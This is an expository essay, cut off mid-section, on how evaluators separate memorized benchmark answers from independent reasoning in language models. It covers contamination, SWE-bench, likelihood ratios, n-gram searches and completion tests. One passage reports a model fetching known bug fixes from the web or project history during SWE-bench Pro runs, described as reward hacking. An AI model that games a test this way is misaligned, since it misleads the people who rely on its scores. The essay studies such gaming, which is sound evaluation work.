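# Telling Memorized Answers from Convergent Reasoning in AI Capability Evaluations

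## What a correct answer can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers that AI developers use to score their models. These models are large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of text and code, much of it from the public internet. Many benchmarks are also on the public internet, so their problems or answers can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination.

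A model that answers a problem correctly may have recalled the answer, or text very close to it, from training (memorization), or worked it out from the problem and general knowledge (derivation). Both can produce identical output, because many problems leave so little choice that solvers who have never seen each other's work reach the same answer. Given this convergence, even an exact match with the reference answer can be weak evidence of memorization.

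*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes by which test items reach training data. Automated scrapers copy the benchmark files. Problems also enter indirectly through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups. Datasets for later training stages include questions modelled on the benchmark, and some practitioners deliberately add test items to raise a score. Paraphrases and translations count as contamination, as do exact copies.

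Training on benchmark questions can raise scores substantially, but so can training on more clean examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each given different further training. Across six benchmarks, the model averaged 42.5 percent after 15,000 clean examples, 53.3 percent after 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, and 61.2 percent after 1.2 million clean examples. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the three versions scored 29.2, 40.0 and 62.5 percent, respectively. Someone who sees only the rise from 29 to 40 cannot tell whether the model practised on more mathematics or on the test.

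This matters because people already have the answers to the test problems and want to know how the model will do on others. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reads a score of 70 percent in a vendor's slides and reorganizes a team around the model, unaware that some of the tasks it passed may have been in its training data. Ganhotra also points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic have attached footnotes about memorization to their own headline coding scores. OpenAI also uses capability scores when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, according to its July 2026 publication *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

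Contamination matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions and found that the two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.997). Those models are several generations old, but contamination that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged for any set of models. But a buyer who needs to know whether a model can do a job at all can't learn that from its rank.

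Recall is not always a fault. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive the name from the question, so a test-taker has to know it already. Where an answer came from matters when a test is meant to measure an ability other than memory. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, places many of the abilities that benchmarks target in this category.

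### How a SWE-bench task works

Much of the evidence about memorization comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of programming tasks built from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss open-source code. Users file issues to report bugs or request features. Programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

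The model receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the repository, which is the project's entire code before the fix. It does not receive the tests or the gold patch, which is the human programmer's fix. The model edits the code, and the grading software runs the hidden tests on the result. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The rest already passed and must still pass, to check that the fix breaks nothing else. The grading software never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so a model can pass with quite different code. Jimenez and colleagues counted that freedom among the benchmark's merits.

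Tasks vary a good deal in how much freedom they leave the programmer. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks chosen after software engineers had screened the originals for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners judged 39 percent of the 500 to be fixable by an experienced engineer in under 15 minutes, and that the gold patches in that group change five lines on average. Issue texts also often suggest a fix, which Brand and Denain consider normal for real bug reports. Two competent programmers with five lines to change and a hint about how to change them may well write nearly the same patch.

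Some tasks have hidden tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

### The odds that an answer came from memory

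Forensic scientists have a standard formula for weighing a piece of evidence between two rival explanations. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* states it in its usual form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of its rival, before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

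The ratio is different from the probability of the explanation, though the two are easily confused. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* illustrates the difference with a doping case. A DNA scientist can say how probable the laboratory results are if the urine came from the athlete's sister. To say how probable it is that the urine came from the sister, the scientist would need other information, such as whether the athlete has a sister.

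A model can answer a benchmark question correctly by recalling the answer or by deriving it. A model that has memorized the answer will give it with probability close to 1, while a model that has not must derive it and succeeds with some probability *a*. A correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1/*a* in favor of memorization.

Suppose the prior odds that the model has the answer in memory are 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance. This is a plausible starting point. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's ID and fragments of the issue, without the code. Human experts judged that each model could recall concrete patch or test content for more than 18 percent of SWE-bench Verified.

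- If *a* = 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A correct answer moves the probability of memorization from 20 percent to 22 percent.
- If *a* = 0.01, the ratio is 100. The odds become 25 to 1, a probability of 96 percent.

SWE-bench scores have gone from near the bottom of this range to near the top, so a correct answer that would have been surprising in 2023 is now expected. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 percent on the Verified subset, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the benchmark as archived because scores have saturated.

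An easy problem can also have a low *a* if its tests require something missing from the description. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or file path that was neither stated in the description nor inferable from it. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for comparable units without one. Success on such a task is better evidence of where the answer came from than success on an ordinary one.

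The numerator in 1/*a* applies to a model that can recall the answer, which exposure in training does not guarantee. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained the language model BERT on text that included labelled test items and found that a model could memorize the labels without exploiting them when tested. The AIME figures above show the same gap between exposure and recall. The model trained on three copies of the exam got only 40.0 percent right, compared with 29.2 percent for the version trained on 15,000 clean examples, so a correct answer was about 1.4 times as likely from the contaminated model. If the question is whether a model saw the answer, rather than whether it can recall it, a correct answer is weaker evidence than 1/*a* suggests.

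### The circularity

A worse difficulty is that *a*, the chance that a model solves the problem unaided, is the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. An evaluator needs *a* to judge whether the correct answers came from memory, but has to know which answers came from memory to calculate *a*.

The same score can come from very different combinations of memorization and problem-solving ability. Let *q* be the share of answers that a model has memorized, and let *a* be the share of the remaining problems that it can solve. If it always gets the memorized answers right and the remaining problems are equally hard, its score is *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*. A score of 97 percent fits a model that memorized nothing and can solve 97 percent of the problems, but it fits equally well a model that memorized 70 percent and can solve 90 percent of the rest, or one that memorized 94 percent and can solve half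 of the rest. Under these assumptions, memorization can only raise the score, so *a* can be no higher than the score, but at 97 percent that limit rules out almost nothing.

One remedy is to estimate *a* from clean models, meaning those that cannot have seen the test. Xiao and Cheng used training dates to identify them. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no clean model, because nearly every model was newer than nearly every benchmark. A larger set of 69 models contained only a few clean ones, which were old and weak. Exposure and capability had risen together, and on one mathematics benchmark the sign of the estimated effect of exposure depended on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the same items.

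Examiners faced this problem earlier with human candidates. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) examines how to detect leaked questions in a German medical admissions test. To tell whether a reused question has become suspiciously easy, an examiner must first put candidates from two years on a common scale using questions that have not leaked, but the examiner needs that scale to identify those questions.

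Zimmermann and colleagues found two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that this year's applicants are about as able as last year's. That is reasonable for German school leavers but not for AI models, whose best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The second is to look for groups of questions that the same candidates get right together more often than their ability explains. This works when only some candidates have had access to the leak. Zimmermann and colleagues note that detection becomes harder again once virtually everyone is cheating. That may be close to the normal case for public benchmarks.

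### What extra detail adds

A correct answer usually includes details that can help distinguish memory from independent reasoning. Let *a* be the chance that an independent solver gets the problem right, and *d* the chance that a solver who does so also produces a particular detail of the reference answer. If a model working from memory would reproduce both the answer and the detail, the likelihood ratio favoring memory is about 1/(*a* × *d*). If every correct solver would include the detail, *d* is 1 and even an exact match on it adds no evidence.

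An AIME answer is the limiting case. Everyone who solves the problem gets the same integer, so matching the answer key shows only that the answer is correct, and the ratio stays at 1/*a*.

A short regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to check text, leaves slightly more room for correct answers to differ. One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, whose username check wrongly accepted names that ended in a line break. The gold patch changes `^[\w.@+-]+$` to `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. A model could produce this odd-looking string without having memorized it, because most of the string was already in the file, and the issue text, Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, proposes `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, which already contains the crucial `\Z`. Only the opening symbol is left to choose. The programmer who wrote the fix checked that `^` and `\A`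 behave identically here and went back to `^`. If half of all independent solvers would also choose `^`, *d* is 0.5, and with *a* at 0.9 the ratio is 2.2.

A code comment is a note to human readers that the computer ignores. One in Astropy, a library for astronomers, reads "Structured ndarray gets viewed as a mixin unless already a valid mixin class". Python does not require that wording, or any comment at all. If one programmer in 10,000 would write the same words, the ratio is about 11,000 even when *a* is 0.9. However, the comment belongs to old code that the gold patch deletes, so in an ordinary test run the model can read it in the repository. Quoting it is better evidence of memorization when the model has not been given the file, as happened in an audit by OpenAI. Even then, the quote shows familiarity with Astropy's code, but not necessarily with the fix.

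These values of *d* are illustrative guesses. Real values have to come from control solvers (people or models known not to have seen the answer), whose work shows how often independent solutions match.

### Five views of the evidence

People who build and study benchmarks disagree about what evidence would show where an answer came from. Some think exposure to the test material alone disqualifies a score, whether or not the model used what it saw. Others treat reproduction of the reference answer as proof of memorization. A third group counts only similarities that the task did not require as evidence of memorization, much as courts in copyright cases set aside similarities that function or convention dictates. Some evaluators hold that only changed or new problems can settle the question, and some researchers doubt that anyone can cleanly separate recall from derivation in a trained model.

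## The view that exposure to the answer disqualifies a score

Some evaluators discard an AI model's result once they find the test material in its training data, just as a school voids a student's mark if it learns that the student saw the exam paper in advance. The school doesn't have to prove that the student used what they saw, and the student can't save the mark by arguing that they would have passed anyway. The mark was meant to predict how the student would do on unfamiliar questions, and nobody can now rely on it for that.

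This rule avoids the circularity described above, because an evaluator who excludes the exposed problems doesn't need to know how often the model would have solved them unaided. Exposure also depends only on what the training data contains, so anyone who has that data can check for it without a theory of what happens inside the model.

A search that finds nothing would be even more useful, because a model can't recall what it never saw. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted the 0.13 percent of training documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, then trained new models from scratch. It argues that such a model "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on", but that follows only if the search finds every copy.

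### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that a test item shares with a training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a current version that uses runs of eight words. The developers convert each 8-gram in the benchmark to a short code and store the codes in an index for fast lookup. They then delete the training documents that contain a matching 8-gram.

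Suppose a benchmark asks, "How many ways can eight people sit around a round table?" The answer is 5,040 if only the order around the table matters. The question has 11 words, so it contains four 8-grams, the first of which is "how many ways can eight people sit around". Here is how the search would treat three possible training documents:

| Text in the training document | 8-grams shared with the question | Correct answer |
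|---|---|---|
| "How many ways can eight people sit around a round table? 5,040." | 4 of 4 | 5,040 |
| "How many ways can eight people sit around a round table if two of them refuse to sit together?" | 4 of 4 | 3,600 |
| "Eight guests at a circular table have 7! = 5,040 possible seatings." | 0 of 4 | 5,040 |

The search finds the copy in the first row. It also flags the second text, a different problem with a different answer, and misses the third, which reveals the answer.

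Some developers measure how much two texts overlap instead of acting on a single match. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams found in either. Beam's n-grams are seven characters long, but the calculation is the same for words. The second text in the table has twelve 8-grams, including all four from the question, so its similarity to the question is 4/12, or 0.33. A high threshold would correctly not flag this text, but it would also miss a long web page that quotes the question word for word, because the rest of the page would lower the similarity.

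The length of the run is largely a matter of convention. OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020 and 50 characters for GPT-4, and some researchers still follow the GPT-3 rule. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that early studies used different lengths and cleaned the text differently, so their results are not directly comparable. A 13-word search cannot flag the round-table question, which has only 11 words.

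Anyone can count exact copies of a passage in some public collections of training text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses Infini-gram, an index that returns how many times a given sequence occurs. The count is a minimum because the search misses copies that differ even by a curly quotation mark or a line break. A count of zero could also mean that the index is broken, so the researchers begin each batch by searching for the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which they know are in the collection, and reject the batch if the search doesn't find them.

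Only the developer can search the training data of a closed model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two such searches for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic picked questions whose answers had distinctive wording, since a search for an answer like "blue" would return too many irrelevant pages, and searched all of its pre-training data for exact matches. It also searched for the images. Its filter for image benchmarks drops any training sample whose image has the same perceptual hash as a test image. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of how a picture looks, and it usually survives resizing. Despite this filter, Anthropic found most of the CharXiv questions and answers in its data as text.

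Benchmark creators can add a canary string to their files, a long random sequence of characters that model developers can search for to filter those files out of training data. Nobody would produce such a string independently, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly seen it. Several models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the canary string of a benchmark called BIG-bench. But blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string, so a model may have learned it without seeing any test questions. The filter also misses questions that someone posts on a forum without the string.

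### The score that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic left out Mythos Preview's result on MMMU-Pro, which it would normally have reported. The benchmark consists of questions about images and draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the model's training data, mostly in textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents, and could not determine how much this had affected the score.

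Anthropic did not apply the same rule to every exposed benchmark. It published a CharXiv score of 86.1 percent because Mythos Preview had done no worse on altered versions of the questions. Few MMMU-Pro questions could be altered without changing their difficulty. Anthropic seems to have treated exposure as a reason for doubt that other evidence can remove, which is milder than the school's rule.

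Anthropic also published a score of 86.9 percent on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, while warning that some answers had leaked online and probably entered the training data. The leaked answers were hard to identify, so a strict rule against exposure would have meant discarding the whole benchmark. To estimate the effect of the leak, Anthropic ran the model without web access or its usual thinking step, and it still got 24.0 percent right. Some of those responses were long and worked towards the answer from general knowledge. Among the short responses, 15.1 percent were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

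### Matches without copying

An n-gram search can flag a problem that nobody copied, because people in the same field often write the same thing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *WirelessMathBench-XL*, a benchmark of 4,027 mathematical problems drawn from 836 papers, most of them on wireless communication. They searched a public collection of scientific papers, the latest from March 2023, for 13-word runs from the problems and found at least one match for 174 problems.

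The most heavily matched problem, about delays in software systems, had 159 matches across 75 documents. The matching text was the standard definition of a graph as a set of points and a set of connections, *G* = (*V*, *E*). In the benchmark's test portion, the most heavily matched problem had 49 matches, all to a standard way of writing the matrix for a reflecting surface. Both problems come from papers that appeared after the collection ended, so the collection can't contain those papers.

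These dates make it possible to estimate how much a match is worth. Li and colleagues give the share of test problems with a match, separately for source papers that are too new to be in the collection and for older ones:

| Length of run | Paper too new to be in the collection | Older paper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 64.5% | 74.9% | 1.2 |
| 13 words | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.8 |
| 15 words | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 |

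The last column approximates the likelihood ratio introduced earlier. A 13-word match is only 1.8 times as common when the source paper could have been in the collection as when it could not. The ratios are imprecise, since only 30 of the 800 test problems matched at that length and an older paper is not necessarily in the collection. Still, they are far too low for a match to settle whether a problem was exposed.

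Researchers can also find a question without finding its answer. Li and colleagues searched for the text that a model receives, without the solution. When they searched for the answers separately, they found matches for three of the 800 test problems. Removing the 30 flagged problems changed every model's score by less than one point, but so few problems could not have raised the best models' scores by much more than half a point.

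### Exposure without a visible advantage

Even a real copy of the answer in the training data doesn't show that the model used it. Copyright courts likewise treat access to an earlier work as only part of the case for copying. One way to look for an effect is to compare the model's scores on problems that have solutions online with its scores on problems that don't.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared AI models' scores on university-level proof problems with and without solutions online. They took 272 problems from textbooks and graduate exams, reworded them, and had an AI research agent search the web for solutions. The agent found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126, and the researchers set aside the other 58 as unclear. Five models attempted the problems, and human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.826 where the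 agent found solutions and 0.809 where it found none. The pass rates were 70.4 and 69.3 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison is too weak to support Gonzalez and colleagues' conclusion that success on their benchmark reflects genuine deduction. Their test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.05 for the difference in average scores, so online solutions could still have raised the average score by five points out of 100. A solution that is absent from the web may also have reached the training data through a digitized book, in which case both groups contain exposed problems. However, the result counts against discarding the 88 problems merely because someone has posted a solution. An evaluator who did so would lose two-fifths of the classified problems to remove an advantage that the study could not detect.

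### Copies that escape the search

*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find a paraphrased or translated test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public, to see how many such items remained. They converted texts to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. For each test item, they took the closest training texts and asked a language model whether each was a semantic duplicate, meaning a differently worded text from which a model could learn to solve the item.

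They found a semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set drawn from programming competitions. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. The CodeForces figure depends on how many candidate matches are checked for each problem. Only 28.4 percent of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and checking 100 candidates gives even a careful judge many chances to make a mistake. Exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, had also slipped into the training data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

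Developers have begun to use similar methods themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that combines embeddings with a language-model judge. The filter removed about 0.09 percent of the samples used in the later stages of training, and these matched 6.0 percent of the questions in 30 benchmarks. A small share of the training data can therefore cover a much larger share of a test. *K2-Horizon* calls contamination rare because its search matched at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any part of its data, but that figure doesn't measure how many test questions were affected.

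Widening the search in this way makes convergence a bigger problem. One of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues print is a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. This is a stock exercise for people learning to program, so someone could have written the training example without ever seeing MBPP. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes further and counts any related information that is sufficient to point a model towards the correct answer, which would include the equivalent of a student's homework.

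Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on material from half of the MBPP test and then tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half used for training and by only 2.4 points on the other half, as expected if the model was recalling answers. Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the first half and 7.2 on the second. It also raised the score on a separate programming benchmark from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, so in that case the model seems to have learned something about programming.

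The results on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in long stories, are less reassuring. Training on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the test raised accuracy on both halves from 66 percent to between 85 and 88 percent. The model can't have recalled answers to the half it had never seen. But its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed near chance, so it may have learned only how to handle this test. A defender of the exposure rule can fairly say that such a score misleads a buyer even if the model recalled nothing.

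### Looking up the answer during the test

A model working as an agent, able to run commands and browse the web, can also encounter the answer during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the benchmark. It also has another model read the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from a source about the test, even if the agent could have worked it out.

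Coding benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable because the fix is already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the code-editor company Cursor, examines runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63 percent of its successful runs, the model retrieved the known fix instead of deriving one. Usually it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. Less often, it found the fix in the project's stored history.

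This is the best kind of evidence for the exposure view. The transcript records the command that fetched the fix and the nearly identical patch that followed, so an evaluator can see that the model both got the answer and used it. Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. A separate academic audit, summarized in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), found a drop of about 21 points for one leading model.

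However, the figures for Opus 4.8 also show how far the exposure rule can underrate a model. The runs that succeeded after retrieving the fix made up about 55 percent of all tasks (63 percent of 87.1). If Jain had disqualified them, the score would have been 32 percent, less than half of what the model achieved when it couldn't retrieve the fixes. If the remaining tasks had the same results in both tests, Opus 4.8 could solve about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer without retrieving the fixes. Some of those solutions may still have come from memory, since cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

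## The view that reproducing the reference answer proves memorization

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they can only give the model inputs and study its outputs. If a model reproduces the reference answer, or the exact wording of a test question, many evaluators conclude that it has memorized the text.

Behavior can be better evidence than a search, because a model that recites the answer clearly has it available, wherever the copy came from. OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

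The argument depends on how improbable a long coincidence is. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose someone who has never seen a passage has an even chance of guessing each next token. The chance of guessing 25 in a row is about 1 in 34 million, so an exact match would be overwhelming evidence of memorization. But if the passage is so conventional that each guess has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance of guessing all 25 is 60 percent, and an exact match is at most 1.7 times as likely with memorization as without it. A method that allows for convergence therefore has to establish how predictable the matching text was.

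### Likelihood tests

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the training text, so the model should assign that text an unusually high probability. The simplest test averages the log probabilities of a text's tokens and classifies the text as training data if the average is high. Researchers often express this average as perplexity, which is low when the text is probable.

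Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, refined the test. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, even if the rest is easy to predict. Their method, Min-K% Prob, ignores the easy tokens and averages only the least probable ones:

Min-K% Prob = (1/*E*) × the sum of log *p*(token | preceding tokens) over the *E* least probable tokens

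Scoring only the 20 percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities gave the best results. In a ten-token sentence, that means two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the score, which is the average of their natural logs, is −2.0. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the score is −5.8, and the sentence is less likely to come from the training data.

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on 394 older Wikipedia pages about events, which the models had probably seen, and 394 pages about events from 2023 onward, which were too recent for the models' training. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67, so even the better test ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

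One reason for the errors is that a model can predict unseen text well from common phrases and familiar structures, as Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. The problem is worse for benchmark answers. A model that can solve an AIME problem will assign the correct integer a high probability after working through the steps, whether or not it has seen the problem before. A likelihood test on the answer would then mostly measure ability.

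Difficulty calibration is a partial remedy. The evaluator runs the same text through a control solver, a reference model trained on similar data that does not include the text, and counts only the extra probability that the target model assigns. This works fairly well where researchers can build a suitable reference model. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, a calibrated test reached an AUC of 0.89 on models trained on test questions, compared with about 0.73 for Min-K% and similar tests.

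Calibration is rarely practical for a model's original training data. As Shi and colleagues explain, the evaluator would need to know what kind of data the developer used and then pay to train a second large model on it. They tried a smaller model from the target model's family as the reference, but the AUC was only 0.66, slightly below that of plain perplexity. The smaller models in a family had learned from the same data as the larger ones, so they weren't clean controls.

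Ke and colleagues use the target model's own uncertainty instead of a second model. They measure it as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Their score is *L* − *λH*, where *L* is the average negative log probability of the actual tokens, *H* is the average entropy and *λ* is a positive constant. A lower score is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the text.

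Suppose a model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5. In a conventional sentence, the remaining 0.5 may all go to one alternative, such as "a" instead of "the". The entropy is then 0.69 and, with *λ* set to 1, the token's score is 0. In a less predictable sentence, 50 alternatives may share the remaining 0.5 equally, which gives an entropy of 2.65 and a score of −1.96. The two tokens would score the same on a plain likelihood test, but here the second token's lower score indicates stronger evidence of exposure, because the model gave the right token a much higher probability than any of the many plausible alternatives.

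The adjustment improved average AUC by at most 3.5 percent. It also fails in the case that matters most for convergence, when a model is certain of every token and right every time. *L* and *H* are then both 0, and so is the score, whether the answer was memorized or was the only one possible. Calibrated likelihood tests make some allowance for convergence, unlike plain ones. Both kinds need token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often restrict.

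### Completing a truncated question

A completion test needs only the model's output. The evaluator gives the model the first part of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. In guided prompting, an early version that Golchin and Surdeanu introduced in 2023, the prompt also names the benchmark the text comes from. The evaluator then compares the output with what the model produces without the name. A conventional ending should appear with either prompt, so the comparison partly accounts for convergence.

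Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a completion test to check their suspicion that Qwen2.5, a family of open models, had memorized MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favors the attempts that earn a reward, had improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. The same training had done little for Llama 3.1, a model of similar size.

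They cut off each question after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its text and had the models continue. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about whether 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama wrote a different question about divisors. The table shows how often two of the models reproduced the rest of a question exactly. The last two benchmarks are newer than both models.

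| Benchmark | Model | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Llama 3.1-8B | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

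The newer problems give a background rate for convergence. With 80 percent of the text shown, both models completed some of these problems, which they could not have memorized. Mathematics questions often end with a stock request such as "Find *m* + *n*", so the ending can be guessed. With 60 percent shown, Qwen completed more than half of MATH-500 but none of the 130 newer problems. That result is hard to reconcile with a true background rate much above 2.3 percent. Even at that rate, exact completions would be more than 20 times as common on MATH-500.

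This is strong evidence that Qwen memorized many of the questions, but weaker evidence that it memorized the answers. Given 60 percent of the text, Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.0 percent on LiveMathBench. But a model that can recall the rest of a question can then solve it in the usual way. Wu and colleagues found coherent working in the correct responses they inspected and took it as a sign that the training data may have included worked solutions, but coherent working is equally consistent with Qwen deriving the answers.

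Wu and colleagues also repeated the random-reward experiment on arithmetic problems they had just generated. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement on these problems, and the researchers concluded that on MATH-500 such rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. However, the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They were long calculations, often with many decimal places in the answer, and training with correct rewards gave partial credit for a close answer.

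A completion rate is hard to interpret without a comparison set. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models the code just before each change in a gold patch, without the issue text. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The paper reports this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so it offers no comparison rate. A changed section can be a single line, and a model that had never seen the fix would sometimes write the same line.

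### Completing text removed from the training data

Even a word-for-word completion doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch on web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. One mid-sized model did so for about 152,000 documents. For each model, they then deleted every exact copy of the 50-token passages it had completed and trained a new model on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

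Liu and colleagues began with passages that a model had already completed, so the 40 percent is not the rate at which models complete unseen text in general. Near-copies also explain much of it. For every passage they traced, they found a slightly different version still in the training data. The new model had therefore seen nearly the same text, and an evaluator who inferred memorization would have been right in substance.

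When Liu and colleagues deleted all training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1 percent of the passages. More of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. To separate patterns from memory, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 XL, an older model with different training data. If it produced the same continuation, the passage was probably predictable. They found no case of a model independently producing a creative passage.

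*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, another open model. Many of the passages this model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate. Completing such text is poor evidence that a model saw a particular document, because the same words appear in many others. Completing a distinctive passage is much better evidence that the model saw that passage or something very close to it.

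The same research also gives evaluators a reason to prefer completion tests to searches. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, such as a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens at random, so no copy shared a long run of text with the original. After a little training on the copies, even a very small model could complete the original word for word. The completion test therefore found contamination that an n-gram search would have missed.

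### Giving the same answer every time

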